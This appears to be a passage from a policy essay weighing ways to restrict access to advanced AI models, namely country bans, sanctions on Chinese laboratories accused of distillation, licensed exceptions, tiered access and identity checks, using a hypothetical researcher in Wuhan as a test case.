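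The evidence on military use doesn't settle how common compulsion is. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and reports that US officials believe DeepSeek has "willingly" supported military and intelligence work. An army's purchase of software from a willing supplier is good grounds for restricting that supplier, but much weaker evidence about a supermarket chain or a dental practice.

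Country bans may also strengthen the companies they aim to hold back. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the June order against Anthropic showed foreign governments and businesses that relying on American AI is risky. The day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen. On the OpenRouter service, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

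Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so at most the order affected how the company timed and sold it. Developers also choose Chinese models because they are cheap, and most of the rise on OpenRouter came before June. But the concern about trust is reasonable. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) advised businesses to plan for a sudden loss of access to important AI models.

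The effect on mainland China is probably smaller, because OpenAI cut off its API there in 2024 and China's own rules keep many foreign chatbots out. Chinese companies abroad have more choice. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic's ownership rule can keep these customers from using Claude, but they can still get American AI while Anthropic's competitors serve them.

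Country rules also tend to spread to the target's trading partners. According to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers might divert them. Qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Brazilian company with no connection to China now needs a licence because other buyers in Brazil might divert chips there.

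### Rival laboratories

A provider that fears its model will be copied knows most of the likely copiers, because few companies have the computing power and staff to build a leading model from another model's answers. Anthropic has already accused several by name. A provider can refuse these companies without excluding a whole country, but an identity check alone won't reveal a laboratory that works through a reseller's borrowed accounts.

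This is the aim for which UN-style listing fits best. Just Security's article proposes a sequence of measures against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax:

1. The Commerce Department would add the three companies to the Entity List. It would need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that they threatened US national security or foreign policy interests.
2. The president would then create a sanctions programme for the theft of AI capabilities. The government could use it to stop American cloud companies from supplying the three laboratories with computing power for training, and to freeze the assets of the executives, engineers and resellers behind the campaigns.
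3. If the laboratories still didn't stop, the government would freeze their assets too, and could penalise foreign cloud companies that helped them.

At each stage, the government would tell the laboratories what they had to do to reduce the pressure, such as shutting down the networks of false accounts. Anthropic's country list, by contrast, gives a software company in Shenzhen no way to earn removal.

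The proposal has the usual weaknesses of lists. The risk intelligence company Kharon found that some listed Chinese technology companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. China could also retaliate by restricting its exports of critical minerals. Sanctions on resellers look most promising, because a laboratory can't easily hide thousands of accounts without resellers. But many resellers are small enough to reopen under another name.

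The accusations also need careful checking. The US claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that, given the timeline, Fable 5 "likely" had no impact. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the June shutdown. Moonshot may well have copied other Claude models, as Anthropic says, but a government that lists a company should be able to prove the specific charge it makes.

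### Pressing a government to change its conduct

If the aim is to change a government's policy, the provider already knows the target, so checking a student's passport doesn't help. Only a country ban could put any pressure on the government, by making life harder for its citizens. The embargo on Iraq followed the same reasoning. The UN's later targeted sanctions succeeded at coercion less often than at either of their other two purposes.

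An AI ban would probably do even worse, because the people it affects can switch to another model. The sanctioned government may also welcome the ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would use Chinese chips. A government that turns down a better American product to help its own industry is unlikely to make concessions to get that product back.

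The AI companies' published lists include no demand for a change of policy, so a government wouldn't know what it had to do to get its people readmitted. Asset freezes and travel bans on officials at least burden people who can influence the decision.

### Why the UN model carries over only in part

UN listings bind every member state, so a man on the Islamic State and Al-Qaida list should face the same asset freeze in all of them, even if enforcement is uneven. A few companies, most of them in the United States or China, set the rules for access to powerful AI models, and they disagree about whom to serve. If Anthropic refuses the same man, he can try another provider or download a model.

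Companies could share lists of banned users to close this gap. In their 2023 proposal for cloud computing, Egan and Heim recommended that the US government explain how companies could share information about risky customers without breaking competition law. A shared list would hinder resellers, but it would also spread each mistake to every provider that used it. Developers of downloadable models couldn't apply it to copies already in circulation.

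The two systems also use different evidence. The UN lists people to prevent future harm, but based on a record of what they have already done and whom they have helped. An AI company usually has no such record on a new applicant. It is trying to predict what a stranger will do, and most applicants have done nothing wrong.

The comparison with UN targeted sanctions becomes much closer once someone has misused a model. The provider then has records of what the account did and can ban a particular person or company on that evidence. The UN's experience with reasons, appeals and humanitarian exemptions is useful for such bans, but it gives little help with deciding which unknown applicants to admit.

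### A country ban with licensed exceptions

Real systems can combine country and identity rules. A researcher at a university in Wuhan might look for security flaws in infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs to hospital patients. She means no harm, but the state may still learn what she finds. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days, so if she warns a Chinese manufacturer, it has to tell the ministry.

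Under a country ban with licensed exceptions, she has no access unless somebody obtains a licence that covers her. The United States adopted this approach for some chips in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), applicants must certify, for example, that total shipments to China won't exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US users. The licences also require expanded know-your-customer checks on the final recipient.

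A similar licence for an AI model could name her laboratory, limit use to medical devices and require the provider to keep records. Officials could ask whether her university works for the army, which would directly address the compulsion argument. But a chip company can earn billions from a licence, while an AI company might earn a few hundred dollars from her and so has little reason to apply. She will probably remain without access unless the government issues one licence for a class of users, such as medical-device laboratories at universities without military research.

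### Open ordinary models with verified tiers

A provider could instead open its ordinary models to everyone and verify only people who want dangerous capabilities. Shaun Ee and five co-authors proposed a version of this for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design*. They would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to medium-risk ones and reserve the riskiest for selected defenders.

An October 2026 proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, applies the same principle to AI in general. People could use deliberately limited learning models anonymously. Users of more capable models would have to be identified and have their use recorded, and only vetted organisations with approved purposes could use frontier models. The proposal warns against both giving unrestricted access to every new capability and locking down low-risk systems.

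The researcher could use an ordinary model immediately to read the pump's code, prepare lectures or write a paper. Under the strict version of the October proposal, she might have to register first. If she wanted a model that writes exploits, she would need to prove her identity and show her published work. The reviewers would have to consider that her results might reach the ministry. They might let her review code but not develop exploits, or let her test only flaws that the manufacturer had already repaired.

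This design fits the four aims best because it applies the compulsion argument only to capabilities that a state would struggle to get elsewhere. It still needs a blocklist and usage limits to deter distillation from the ordinary models, and an American provider would need a government licence to offer those models in countries under a US embargo. OpenAI has built the tiers but kept its country list, so it would still refuse her.

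Tiers also don't guarantee that the right defenders get access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 12 large technology companies as launch partners, and IAPS notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved. A Lawfare article says that neither Anthropic's small group nor OpenAI's broader programme has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where organisations need them most. For example, even if a researcher finds the flaw in the pump, a hospital still needs someone to install the repair.

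### Identity checks everywhere, with stricter review for some countries

The banking approach would require everyone to verify their identity and check customers from some countries more closely. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 cloud proposal applied a similar idea to foreign customers. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, naming both "non-state actors" and China as concerns, so she expected one check to serve two different aims.

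The researcher would have to send a passport photo before asking her first question, even if she only wanted help with a lecture. Because she lives in China, a reviewer would then ask about her employer, her funding and her project. If the reviewer was satisfied, she would get access, which the current country lists don't allow. But the review might cost more than her subscription brings in, and a cautious company might refuse everyone from China. People without acceptable documents would lose access even to the ordinary models, wherever they lived.

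Universal checks would also make future nationality bans easier. During the June dispute, Anthropic added to its privacy policy that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If the company had been able to cut off only foreigners, Americans would have had much less reason to complain about the order.
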